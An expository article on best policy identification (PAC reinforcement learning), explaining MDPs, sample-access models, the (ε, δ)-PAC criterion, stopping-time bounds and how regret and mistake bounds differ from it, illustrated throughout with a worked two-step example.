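# Best policy identification and PAC reinforcement learning: when has an agent trained enough?

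## The setting: an agent, an unknown environment and a training phase

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and observing the results. The agent has no accurate description of its environment to plan with, only noisy experience. Engineers use such methods for game playing, robot control and, more recently, fine-tuning large language models. Best policy identification, also known as PAC ("probably approximately correct") reinforcement learning, is a theoretical problem in this field. The agent explores an unknown environment, decides when it has seen enough, and outputs a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Researchers study how much experience the agent needs before that policy is, with high probability, close to the best one available.

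In the 2025/26 lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaufmann distinguishes between two goals for an agent, collecting reward while it learns and finding a good policy to apply later. Best policy identification has the second goal. Kaufmann cites Fiechter's 1994 work for this formulation, and describes common practice as training an agent and hoping that its last policies perform well.

### Markov decision processes

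Theorists model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of S states, A actions, transition probabilities and rewards. When the agent takes an action, it receives a reward and the environment moves to a new state at random, according to the transition probabilities. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

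In the finite-horizon version, the agent acts in episodes of a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon, and returns to the start state after each episode. Each reward lies between 0 and 1. The probability pₕ(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and the mean reward rₕ(s, a), may change with the step h.

The agent knows the states, the actions and H, but it has to learn the transition probabilities. Papers differ on whether it knows the rewards. In *Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021), rewards are random and the agent does not know their means. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent knows the reward function, and notes that dropping this assumption adds only minor technical complications.

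A policy π gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each state at each step. It has to depend on the step because the best action can change as the episode runs out. A deterministic policy always picks a single action. The value of a policy, V^π, is its expected total reward over one episode from the start state, and V* is the highest value that any policy reaches. As Chen and colleagues recall, some deterministic policy always attains V* and is also optimal from every other state and step, so randomising offers no advantage.

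### A two-step example

An example environment has horizon 2. In the start state, the agent chooses between action a, which always leads to state X, and action b, which leads to state Y with probability 0.9 and to state Z with probability 0.1. This step gives no reward. In X, Y or Z, the agent again has two actions, and each gives a random reward of 0 or 1. The better and worse actions have mean rewards of 0.50 and 0.40 in X, 0.60 and 0.30 in Y, and 0.10 and 0.09 in Z.

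Someone who knew all these numbers could find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. The method needs one more quantity, the optimal action-value Qₕ*(s, a): the expected reward from step h onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally after that. Write Vₕ*(s) for the largest of these over the actions. Then

Qₕ*(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + Σ pₕ(s′ | s, a) × Vₕ₊₁*(s′), and Vₕ*(s) = maxₐ Qₕ*(s, a),

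where the sum runs over next states s′ and the value after the last step is zero. Textbooks call the procedure backward induction.

The second step is the last, so the best the agent can do there is 0.50 in X, 0.60 in Y and 0.10 in Z. At the first step, action a is worth 0.50 and action b is worth 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.55. So V* = 0.55, and the best first action is b, even though it sometimes leads to Z, the worst state.

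The loss from taking one action and acting optimally afterwards is the action gap, Vₕ*(s) − Qₕ*(s, a). It is zero for an optimal action. The reachability of a state at a given step is the highest probability with which any policy can visit it. In the example the two look like this:

| State | Better action | Worse action | Action gap of the worse action | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 (b) | 0.50 (a) | 0.05 | 1 |
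| X | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| Z | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Wagenmaker and colleagues call the action gap the suboptimality gap, while Tirinzoni, Al Marjani and Kaufmann (2022) call it the value gap in *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs*. To avoid confusion, "value gap" will from now on mean the loss of a whole policy, V* − V^π, which is the quantity that best policy identification is about.

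The example has four states with two actions each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 deterministic policies. Many of them have the same value, because a policy that starts with action a never reaches Y or Z, and one that starts with action b never reaches X.

| First action | Choices at the second step | Number of policies | Value | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | better in Y, better in Z | 2 | 0.550 | 0 |
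| b | better in Y, worse in Z | 2 | 0.549 | 0.001 |
| a | better in X | 4 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| a | worse in X | 4 | 0.400 | 0.150 |
| b | worse in Y, better in Z | 2 | 0.280 | 0.270 |
| b | worse in Y, worse in Z | 2 | 0.279 | 0.271 |

The two tables are linked because the value gap of a deterministic policy is the sum, over all states and steps, of the probability that the policy visits the state at that step times the action gap of the action it takes there. This holds because an action gap is the average drop in the best achievable total when the agent takes that action, and the expected drops over an episode add up to the difference between V* and the policy's value. Opening with a and then choosing badly in X loses 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Opening with b and then choosing badly in Z loses 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. No policy can lose more than that through its choice in Z, since none reaches Z with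 probability above 0.1.

The remark that unknown rewards are a minor complication does not fully apply to this example. If the agent knew the six reward means, it would only have to find out whether b leads to Y more than 80% of the time, since 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) exceeds 0.5 exactly when the probability p is above 0.8. The other comparisons would need no data. Chen and colleagues have in mind large environments, where most of the data is needed to learn the transitions rather than the rewards, as it is here.

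### Three ways to collect experience

How much data the agent needs depends a great deal on how it may collect that data.

The most permissive form of access is generative access, also known as a simulator. The agent names any state, action and step, and gets back an independent sample of what follows. Chen and colleagues credit Kearns and Singh (1999) with the first study of this model. They value it because it separates the statistical problem from exploration, which is unnecessary when the agent can sample any state directly. The model is also realistic in some domains, since engineers have built simulators for driving, robotics and games. In the two-step example, collecting 1,000 samples of an action in Z takes 1,000 queries.

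In episodic online access, the agent gets data only by running episodes. Before each one, it picks a policy based on everything it has seen so far, then follows that policy from the start state for H steps and records the states, actions and rewards. Because the reachability of Z is 0.1, the agent now needs about 10,000 episodes on average to observe Z 1,000 times, all of them opening with b, and no strategy can lower that average. An agent that did not know to open with b might spend many further episodes on a, which never leads to Z.

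Chen and colleagues give two reasons why this setting is harder than the generative one. First, the agent does not know in advance which states it can reach or how to reach them. Second, each policy depends on earlier data, so the samples are not independent, which complicates both the algorithms and the proofs.

The third kind of access has no episodes. The agent follows one continuing trajectory and is never reset. Total reward would grow without limit, so one common choice is to judge a policy by its gain, the long-run average reward per step. In *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory*, Wang (2026) requires the agent to begin from whatever state it is in and return a policy whose gain is within a tolerance ε of the best from every starting state. If the agent needs more data about a remote state, it has to travel there, and every step on the way counts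 towards the number of samples it uses.

The diameter D is the usual measure of how long such journeys can get. It is the largest expected number of steps that the fastest policy needs to go from one state to another, over all ordered pairs of states. If the second step of the example always led back to the start state, a continuing trajectory would look much like a series of episodes. Difficulties arise in environments where getting back takes many steps.

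Chen and colleagues also study a more restricted version with discounted rewards, in which a fixed policy outside the agent's control generates the trajectory. In this version, the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to how often that policy visits its rarest state-action pair.

An agent with generative access can imitate the other two types of access by querying the state it pretends to be in and treating the sampled next state as its new position. Generative access therefore never requires more data. Kaufmann remarks that little is known about the continuing case. The slides give a sample complexity with a leading term proportional to D²/ε² for a single trajectory and D/ε² for a generative model.

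Wang has since removed the extra factor of D. Up to logarithmic factors, and under mild conditions on the size of the environment, both kinds of access need the same worst-case number of samples when each state-action pair has at most two possible next states and ε is at most 1/32. With any number of next states, the proof requires ε² times the smaller of S and D to be at most 1, and outside that range the question is open. The equivalence holds for the hardest environments in a class, but Wang's bound for a particular environment still includes the diameter, in a start-up term and in a term that grows like 1/ε. At modest accuracy, having to travel between states may therefore well add noticeably to the number of samples.

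In offline reinforcement learning, the agent receives a fixed dataset and does not interact with the environment further. It cannot choose what data to collect or when to stop, so the central question of best policy identification does not arise.

### Only the final policy counts

In the formulation of *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026), the agent can stop collecting data after any episode and output its guess at the optimal policy. The agent's success depends only on the value gap of that policy, not on how well the agent performed during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes cumulative regret, the reward lost during data collection, from simple regret, the value gap of the final recommended policy.

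This changes how a sensible agent explores. In the two-step example, every episode that starts with action a has an expected reward 0.05 below that of the best policy. But the agent can see X only by starting with a, and if it knows nothing about X, it cannot tell that b is the better first action. If rewards during training counted, the agent would limit its visits to X. In best policy identification, the lost reward doesn't count, and a visit to X uses one episode, just as a visit to Y does.

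Wagenmaker and colleagues make the point more sharply with a similar environment. In the start state, the optimal action rarely leads to a certain second state, while the other action gives less reward but always leads there. An agent that seeks reward as it trains will mostly take the optimal action, so it will be slow to learn what to do in the second state. If only the final policy matters, the agent can deliberately take the worse action to reach the state it knows least about, and learn the right choice there much sooner.

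Kaufmann illustrates the same idea with a clinical study, in which the experimenter picks a treatment for each patient so as to find the best treatment quickly, without trying to cure the patients in the study. The framework counts only the number of episodes, whatever happens in them. That is about right for a robot in a simulator, but with real patients the harm from bad treatments would also have to be counted, and that is a different problem from best policy identification.

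## What the PAC criterion requires and how best policy identification counts samples

If only the final policy counts, the success criterion must specify how good that policy has to be and how reliably the algorithm has to find it. The standard criterion sets one tolerance for each. It came from work on a different learning problem, ten years before anyone applied it to agents.

### From Valiant's learner to Fiechter's agent

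Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, considered a program that learns a yes-or-no rule, such as whether an object is a table, from random examples for which the answer is yes. The program does not know how frequently each example occurs. Valiant calls a class of rules learnable if a single algorithm, running in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), succeeds for every rule in the class and every set of frequencies. To succeed, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − 1/h for an h the user chooses, produce a rule that never wrongly answers yes and that wrongly answers no on at most a fraction 1/h of examples drawn with the same frequencies.

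Drawing marbles from an urn illustrates why the definition needs both tolerances. Suppose the urn holds a very large number of marbles of S types in unknown proportions, and the learner draws a sample to find out which types are there. No fixed sample size can guarantee finding every type, because one may be extremely rare, so the learner has to accept missing types that together make up, say, 1% of the marbles. This is the "approximately" in "probably approximately correct". The learner might also keep drawing the same type by chance, so it has to accept a small probability of missing more than that, which is the "probably". Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough for tolerances of 1/h, whatever the proportions. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws.

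Valiant used one parameter, h, for both tolerances to keep the results simple, and remarked that two would be more precise. Research on agents uses ε for the permitted error and δ for the permitted probability of failure.

The idea is harder to apply to agents because, unlike programs that learn to classify examples, their decisions determine what they see, as Strehl and Littman (2005) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*. Fiechter (1994), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, handled this by giving the agent a reset operation, so that every sequence of experiments starts in the same initial state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent must produce a policy whose expected value from that state is within ε of the best. Fiechter's algorithm does so in any environment, in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the largest reward, 1/ε,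 1/δ and 1/(1 − β). Here β is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, so 1/(1 − β) is roughly analogous to the horizon H. In the modern setting, the agent still resets at the start of each episode.

Strehl and Littman describe how later authors loosened this set-up. Kearns and Singh observed in 2002 that the reset is not strictly necessary, because some state must recur in any long enough run and can serve as the starting point in hindsight. Kakade proposed in 2003 to judge the agent's behaviour while it learns instead of a policy that it outputs. This leads to a different count, which the next section covers.

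### Bandits, the one-state case

The smallest MDP has one state and horizon 1. The agent picks one of K actions, receives a random reward, and the episode ends. This is the multi-armed bandit, where best policy identification reduces to best-arm identification, which means finding the action with the highest mean reward. A deterministic policy is then a single action, and its value gap equals the action gap. The clinical study in Kaufmann's slides is a bandit problem whose arms are treatments.

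A bandit has only one state, so the agent only has to tell noisy average rewards apart. If the agent samples all K arms equally, Kaufmann gives the number of samples needed for a small error probability δ as roughly (K/Δ²) log(1/δ), where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the runner-up. In the two-step example, the gap is 0.30 in state Y and 0.01 in state Z. By this formula, finding the better action in Z takes 900 times as many samples as in Y, not counting the episodes needed to reach Z.

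### Three rules and one condition

An algorithm for best policy identification has three parts. The sampling rule picks the policy to follow in the next episode, using only data from earlier episodes. The stopping rule decides after each episode whether to continue, also using only the data collected so far, and τ is the number of episodes completed when it ends exploration. The recommendation rule, also called the prediction rule or decision rule, uses the data to choose an output policy π̂, which need not be one the agent has tried. For example, in an algorithm from *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020), π̂ is the policy the agent would have followed next.

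For a class of MDPs and tolerances ε and δ chosen before training, the algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, for every MDP M in the class,

P_M(τ is finite and V* − V^π̂ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The tolerance ε is in units of reward, so how strict a given ε is depends on the scale of the problem. In the two-step example, the worst of the 16 deterministic policies has a value gap of 0.271, so a user who set ε to 0.3 would accept any of them.

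P_M is the probability over the transitions, the rewards and the algorithm's random choices in a training run in M. The policy π̂ and the stopping time τ vary from run to run, but V* is a fixed number that the agent does not know. The criterion assumes no probability distribution over environments and must hold for every MDP in the class, so an algorithm that always succeeds on 99% of them and always fails on the rest is not (ε, 0.05)-PAC.

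Authors also differ on where the policy has to be good. Ménard and colleagues measure the value gap from the start state only. *Best Policy Identification in Linear MDPs* (Taupin, Jedra and Proutière, 2022), whose main setting has discounted rewards and no episodes, requires the policy to be ε-optimal from every state. In the two-step example, a policy could open with b, choose correctly in Y and Z, and take the worse action in X. Its value gap from the start state would be zero because it never visits X, but it would lose 0.10 if it started in X.

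In many algorithms, the stopping and recommendation rules guarantee correctness, and the sampling rule affects only how many samples the agent needs. For example, Wang's test for continuing trajectories is valid however the agent divides its samples among the state-action pairs, provided each pair gets some, but a poor division makes the agent stop later.

### Why one environment is not enough

An algorithm could run no episodes and always output the policy that opens with b and then takes the better action in Y and in Z. In the two-step example, this output is optimal every time, with τ = 0. If the condition had to hold only in that environment, this would be the best possible algorithm, even though it learns nothing.

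Suppose a second environment is identical except that b leads to Y with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9. Opening with b is then worth 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.45, less than the 0.50 from opening with a. The fixed output has a value gap of 0.05 in every run, so for ε = 0.01 it fails with probability 1. An algorithm that is PAC on both environments has to collect enough data to tell them apart.

A result by Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, lets us calculate how much data that is. They measure evidence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data distinguish two probability distributions. If two environments differ only in what one action does in one state, the total evidence in a training run equals the evidence per use of that action times the expected number of uses. Here each use of b in the first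 environment supplies 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116. Take ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and suppose the algorithm outputs deterministic policies. It must then recommend b at least 95% of the time in the first environment and at most 5% of the time in the second, which takes evidence of at least 0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.116 shows that any such algorithm needs at least about 23 episodes on average in the first environment, where the fixed output needed none.

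The guarantee therefore depends on the choice of class. Al Marjani, Garivier and Proutiere, in *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes*, consider MDPs with a unique optimal policy where the agent can reach any state from any other. Without the second property, an agent on a single trajectory might enter a region it cannot leave, and it could never learn whether it would have done better outside. Taupin and colleagues restrict the class differently, to MDPs whose transitions and rewards are linear functions of features the agent knows.

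An algorithm that is PAC on a large class of MDPs is PAC on every smaller class within it, so enlarging the class never reduces the number of samples that the best algorithm needs. The guarantee does not extend outside the class. For example, a theorem about MDPs with fixed transition probabilities does not apply if those probabilities drift during training.

### An algorithm that never stops

A run has three possible outcomes: the agent stops with an ε-optimal policy, stops with a worse one, or never stops. The condition above requires the first outcome to have probability at least 1 − δ, so the other two together have probability at most δ.

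The PAC condition requires the agent to stop and return an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. If it only required the probability of stopping with a policy that is not ε-optimal to be at most δ, an algorithm that explores forever would satisfy it, even for δ = 0, because it never outputs a policy. The failure probabilities in the two versions differ by exactly the probability of not stopping.

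Darwiche Domingues and colleagues define PAC as a limit on errors, which does not require the algorithm to stop. When they prove their lower bound on the expected τ, they assume that the algorithm stops with probability 1, since otherwise its expected τ is infinite in some MDP and the bound holds trivially. Al Marjani and colleagues include stopping in the definition, which requires a correct answer in finite time with probability at least 1 − δ.

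Sensible algorithms can also have this problem. Suppose the two actions in Z have the same mean reward, and a stopping rule waits until the data show that one is better. Declaring either one better would be a mistake, so a rule that seldom makes this mistake will usually never stop. A limit on errors is therefore useful in practice only together with a bound on τ.

### What δ is the probability of

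The probability 1 − δ describes the training procedure, not the policy it returns, which either is ε-optimal or is not. If someone ran an (ε, 0.05)-PAC algorithm 1,000 times from scratch in the same environment, at most 50 runs would fail on average.

δ bounds the probability that training returns a policy more than ε below optimal, not the probability that the policy fails in a given episode. In the two-step example, even the optimal policy earns a reward of 0 in 45% of episodes, because its value is 0.55 and every reward is 0 or 1. If training went wrong and produced a policy with a value gap of 0.15, that policy would earn 0.15 less per episode on average than the optimal policy, no matter how long it was used.

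The criterion also puts no limit on the loss in the runs that fail. To bound the average loss, a user has to combine ε and δ with the worst possible gap. In the example, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the average value gap of the output could be as high as 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.271 ≈ 0.023 if every run stops, which is more than twice ε.

The guarantee also does not carry over to a subset of runs selected afterwards. Suppose 10% of runs stop unusually early, half of these output a bad policy, and all other runs succeed. The overall failure rate is 5%, as guaranteed, but a policy from a run that stopped early has a 50% chance of being bad.

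Someone who trains many agents also has to adjust δ. If 20 independent training runs each fail with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one fails is about 64%. Setting δ = 0.0025 in each run is enough to keep that chance below 5%. Modern bounds on τ typically grow with log(1/δ), which doubles with this change, so the extra safety requires a fairly modest increase in samples.

### Expected, probable and joint bounds on τ

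Because τ is random, "the algorithm needs 10,000 episodes" can mean several things. Al Marjani and colleagues and Taupin and colleagues use the expected value of τ, the average over many runs. Ménard and colleagues prove a high-probability bound, which τ stays below with probability at least 1 − δ.

A high-probability bound on the number of episodes does not limit the average. If 95% of runs stop after 10,000 episodes and the other 5% take ten million, then 10,000 is a valid 95% bound, but the average is 509,500. A bound on the average does give a high-probability bound, though a loose one. By Markov's inequality, a run exceeds 20 times the average with probability at most 1/20, so an average of 10,000 guarantees only that 95% of runs stop within 200,000 episodes.

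It also matters whether the bound on τ and the correctness of the output hold in the same runs. Suppose one theorem bounds τ with probability 0.95 and another guarantees an ε-optimal policy with probability 0.95. The two guarantees may fail in different runs, so together they ensure only a 90% chance of getting a good policy on time. Wang instead states a joint guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stops within the bound and its policy is good enough from every state. Wang claims nothing about the expected stopping time in the runs where this fails.

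None of these bounds is the stopping rule. The bound of Ménard and colleagues depends only on S, A, H, ε and δ, so a user could compute it before training. For an environment with 4 states, 2 actions and horizon 2, and with ε = δ = 0.05, it exceeds 10²² episodes. The algorithm can stop earlier because its stopping rule depends on the data. Researchers use such bounds mainly to see how they scale with the problem's parameters. Wang's bound depends on the diameter, which the agent does not know, so it is useful only for analysing the algorithm.

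### Episodes and transitions

One episode contains H transitions, so an agent that uses τ episodes observes Hτ transitions. In the two-step example, 10,000 episodes are 20,000 transitions. Forgetting this conversion can reverse a comparison. Up to logarithmic factors and for small ε, the algorithm of Ménard and colleagues needs H³SA/ε² episodes with online access, which is H⁴SA/ε² transitions. They report the same rate, H⁴SA/ε² samples, as the best possible with generative access. Comparing episodes directly with samples would make online access appear to need fewer by a factor of H. It can't need fewer, because an agent with generative access can imitate an online one.

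On a single continuing trajectory, τ counts steps, and Wang includes those spent on attempts that the algorithm abandons.

### When "best" means near-best

Many authors, including Ménard and colleagues, use "best policy identification" to mean finding an ε-optimal policy with ε above 0, although the name suggests finding an optimal one. Others mean exact identification, where ε = 0. Al Marjani and colleagues introduce the problem with an ε-optimal output, then analyse the exact version and leave the ε-optimal version for future work. Taupin and colleagues treat exact identification as a special case of their results.

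In the two-step example, the choice of ε greatly affects how much data the agent needs. With ε = 0.001 or more, either action in Z is acceptable, since the wrong one lowers the expected return by at most 0.001. With ε = 0, the agent has to find out which action is better. If it takes each action equally often and picks the one with the higher average reward, it needs about 4,650 visits per action to be right 95% of the time. Since only one episode in ten reaches Z, this takes about 93,000 episodes.

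| Work | One unit of τ | How it measures τ | ε | Where the policy must be good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ménard and colleagues | An episode | Bound with probability 1 − δ | Above 0 | Start state |
| Darwiche Domingues and colleagues | An episode | Expected value | Above 0 | Average over starting states |
| Al Marjani and colleagues | A step on one trajectory | Expected value | 0 | Every state |
| Taupin and colleagues, main setting | A sample from a simulator | Expected value | 0 or above | Every state |
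| Wang | A step on one trajectory | Joint bound with correctness | Above 0 | Every state |

Even results that seem to match can differ in one of these columns. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove that, for any PAC algorithm, the expected τ in some MDP is at least a constant times (H³SA/ε²) log(1/δ), and they describe the algorithm of Ménard and colleagues as matching this rate. Both results count episodes and allow a positive ε, but the lower bound is on the expected τ, while the bound for the algorithm holds for τ itself with probability at least 1 − δ. The rates match closely, but they bound different quantities.

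## Regret, mistake counts and fixed budgets: guarantees without a stopping rule

Several other measures of how efficiently an agent learns never require it to stop. Results based on them can be mistaken for answers to when training is complete, so it is important to be exact about what they guarantee.

In episode k = 1, 2, 3, …, the agent follows a policy πₖ with value gap Δₖ = V* − V^πₖ. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) treats the common criteria as different summaries of this sequence of gaps. The agent never observes the gaps, only rewards, which are too noisy for a single episode to reveal much about them.

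### Regret

The cumulative regret after T episodes is the sum of the gaps, R(T) = Δ₁ + … + Δ_T. In episodic MDPs, the worst-case regret of good algorithms grows like √T, so the average regret per episode shrinks like 1/√T.

Regret is a sum, so it does not distinguish a few large gaps from many small ones. Dann and colleagues note that in drug treatment this is the difference between rare severe complications and frequent minor side effects. They also prove that an algorithm can satisfy a regret bound and still make infinitely many mistakes. For example, an agent in the two-step example could follow the worst policy, with a gap of 0.271, in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the optimal policy in all the others. After a million episodes it would have followed the worst policy 20 times, and its regret would be about 5.4, far below √T = 1,000. It would follow the worst policy again in episode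 1,048,576 and at every later power of two.

### Counting mistakes

With discounted rewards, an algorithm by Kearns and Singh halts when it reaches a state from which it has a near-optimal policy. In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade (2003) started from this algorithm but thought the halting unnecessary, and instead asked how many time steps the agent spends acting substantially worse than optimally over the whole run.

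The definition applies to an agent on a single trajectory with discounted rewards. Step t is a mistake if the expected discounted reward from continuing to run the algorithm from the current state is more than ε below that state's optimal value. Kakade called the number of mistakes the sample complexity of exploration, so in this literature "sample complexity" can mean the number of mistakes rather than the amount of data. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) calls an algorithm PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes is at most a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The definition is still in use, for example in *EUBRL* (2025).

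Kakade's upper bound on the number of mistakes does not grow with the length of the run. It scales with S²A, roughly the number of transition probabilities in the environment, while the lower bound scales only with SA. Strehl and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, R-MAX makes at most S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) mistakes and Delayed Q-learning at most SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸). The Delayed Q-learning bound is better when there are many states, and the R-MAX bound is better when ε is small or γ is close to 1.

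In the episodic setting, a mistake is an episode with Δₖ > ε, and N_ε is the number of such episodes over an infinite run. Dann and colleagues call an algorithm (ε, δ)-PAC if N_ε stays below a suitable polynomial with probability at least 1 − δ. The term has a different meaning in best policy identification, so we call Dann and colleagues' property a mistake bound.

If an agent identifies an ε-optimal policy after τ episodes and then follows it forever, it makes at most τ mistakes, so a bound on τ is also a mistake bound. The converse is false because a mistake bound does not limit when the mistakes happen.

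### Why a mistake bound does not date the last mistake

Suppose an algorithm guarantees that, with probability 0.95, at most 1,000 episodes will ever have a gap above 0.01. Here are three agents in the two-step example that are all consistent with this bound:

| Agent | Value gaps | Regret after 1,000,000 episodes | Episodes with gap above 0.01 | Last such episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 in every episode | 1,000 | 0 | none |
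| B | 0.271 in the first 1,000 episodes, then 0 | 271 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C | 0.271 in every thousandth episode up to 1,000,000, otherwise 0 | 271 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

B and C have the same regret and the same number of mistakes, but if C's training ended after a million episodes, its latest policy would be the worst in the environment. Strehl and colleagues state that the PAC-MDP definition doesn't limit when the agent acts badly or how badly it acts. In Valiant's framework, by contrast, the learner must make all its mistakes before it gives its answer.

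The user can't wait until the agent has used up its allowance of 1,000 mistakes, because nobody can see the gaps and count the mistakes. A mistake late in training is also plausible. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that sharp drops in performance are common during learning, for instance when an agent begins to explore a new part of the state space.

A bound of 1,000 mistakes implies that at least one of the first 1,001 policies is ε-optimal, but the agent cannot tell which one. In *Policy Certificates*, the agent announces before each episode an upper bound, computed from its data, on the gap of the policy it is about to follow. If at most 1,000 of these bounds ever exceed ε, then at least one of the first 1,001 is at most ε, and the agent can see which.

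Without such certificates, a user can still pick a past policy at random. If the agent runs for K episodes and makes at most 1,000 mistakes, the chance of picking a bad policy is at most 1,000/K. If the mistake bound holds with probability 0.975, keeping the total probability of failure to at most 5% takes 40,000 episodes, which is 40 times the mistake bound.

### Small mistakes for ever

Agent A is suboptimal in every episode but makes no mistakes at ε = 0.01. With ε = 0.06, an agent could take a as its first action in every episode, lose 0.05 each time, and give up 50,000 units of reward over a million episodes without making a mistake. Dann and colleagues point out that many algorithms with mistake bounds stop learning by design once they have an ε-optimal policy. This is acceptable for best policy identification, since the user chose ε and asked only for an ε-optimal policy. But a mistake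 bound for one ε doesn't guarantee convergence to an optimal policy.

Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can both make finitely many mistakes at every ε and have low expected regret. Take a bandit with two arms whose mean rewards are 0.55 and 0.50, and a second bandit where they are 0.55 and 0.60. Suppose that in the first bandit the agent has some chance, however small, of giving up on the second arm after N tries. The rewards that led it to give up could also occur in the second bandit, with a smaller but positive probability. The agent would then lose 0.05 on average in every later episode, so its expected regret would grow in proportion to T. To avoid this, the agent has to keep trying the second arm forever in the first bandit too, so it makes infinitely many mistakes there for any ε below 0.05.

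### Uniform-PAC

Bounding regret with high probability instead of in expectation avoids this problem, because it allows the agent to go permanently wrong in a fraction δ of runs. Dann and colleagues call an algorithm Uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes N_ε is below a polynomial in 1/ε (and in S, A, H and log(1/δ)) for all ε > 0 at once. In a run where this holds, agent A's constant gap of 0.001 is impossible, because it would produce infinitely many mistakes at ε = 0.0005. The gaps must shrink to zero, so the agent converges to optimal policies.

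Uniform-PAC also gives good regret bounds, because regret is the area under the mistake curve: adding up the gaps is the same as integrating the number of episodes whose gap exceeds ε over all ε. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, writes this as

R(K) ≤ ∫₀ᴴ min(K, N(ε, δ)) dε,

where N(ε, δ) is the mistake bound and K the number of episodes. If N(ε, δ) = C/ε² for some constant C, the integral is at most 2√(CK), which has the √K growth of the best regret bounds. A mistake bound for a single ε does worse. At most C/ε² episodes lose up to H each and the rest lose up to ε each, so the regret is at most CH/ε² + εK. Choosing the best ε for a known K gives growth like K^(2/3). Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 against 1,000.

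Uniform-PAC needs a change in how the agent explores. Many algorithms explore optimistically, taking the action with the highest estimated value plus an error margin in each state. In earlier algorithms with regret guarantees, the margin for an action tried n times was proportional to √(log k / n), where k is the number of episodes so far. An untried action's margin therefore widens as k grows, so the agent tries every action infinitely often. UBEV, the algorithm of Dann and colleagues, uses margins proportional to √(log log n / n), which depend on the action's own count and hold for all n simultaneously, so the agent can permanently stop taking a bad action. With probability at least 1 − δ, UBEV makes at most SAH⁴/ε² mistakes for every ε below 1/(S²A), up to constants and logarithmic factors, and its regret is of order H²√(SAT) once T is large.

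Even this guarantee bounds the number of episodes with a gap above ε but not when the last one occurs. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same criticism, that a Uniform-PAC algorithm with good cumulative performance can still play bad policies in some late rounds.

### Turning low regret into one policy

If the average gap over T episodes is small, most of the T policies must be good. An obvious way to get a single policy from a low-regret algorithm is therefore to run it for a fixed number of episodes and output one of its past policies uniformly at random. Ménard and colleagues, who trace the suggestion to Jin and colleagues (2018), work out how many episodes this requires.

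Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ′, the regret is at most C√(H³SA log(1/δ′) T) for some constant C. Dividing by T bounds the average gap. In the remaining runs the gap is at most H, so the expected gap of the randomly chosen policy is at most

C√(H³SA log(1/δ′) / T) + δ′H.

By Markov's inequality, the gap exceeds ε with probability at most the expected gap divided by ε, so the expected gap has to be at most εδ. Setting δ′ = εδ/(2H) makes the second term εδ/2. The first term falls to the same level once T is proportional to

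(H³SA / (ε²δ²)) × log(2H/(εδ)).

The problem is the factor 1/δ², which is 400 at δ = 0.05 and 10,000 at δ = 0.01. The usual factor, log(1/δ), is about 3 and 4.6 at these values.

So many episodes are needed because a small average gap still allows a minority of the policies to be bad. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the expected gap has to be at most 0.0005. At any larger average, more than 5% of the policies could have gaps slightly above 0.01 while the rest are optimal. Since the average gap falls like 1/√T, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0005, a factor of 20, takes 400 times as many episodes.

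A better output would be a single policy whose gap equals the average gap, which Ménard and colleagues call the average policy. Its gap would be below ε with probability 1 − δ after a number of episodes that grows only with log(1/δ). It visits each state and takes each action there as often as the past policies did on average, which is different from averaging their action probabilities in each state. In the two-step example, a policy that opens with b and chooses well in Y and Z but badly in X is worth 0.55, and one that opens with a and chooses well in X and Z but badly in Y is worth 0.50. Averaging their action probabilities in each state gives a policy worth only about 0.43, because it includes each policy's bad choice in a state that policy never reaches. Those choices don't affect the average policy, which is worth 0.525.

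To build it, the agent has to weight each past policy's choice in a state by the probability that the policy reaches that state. Those probabilities depend on the transitions, which the agent does not know.

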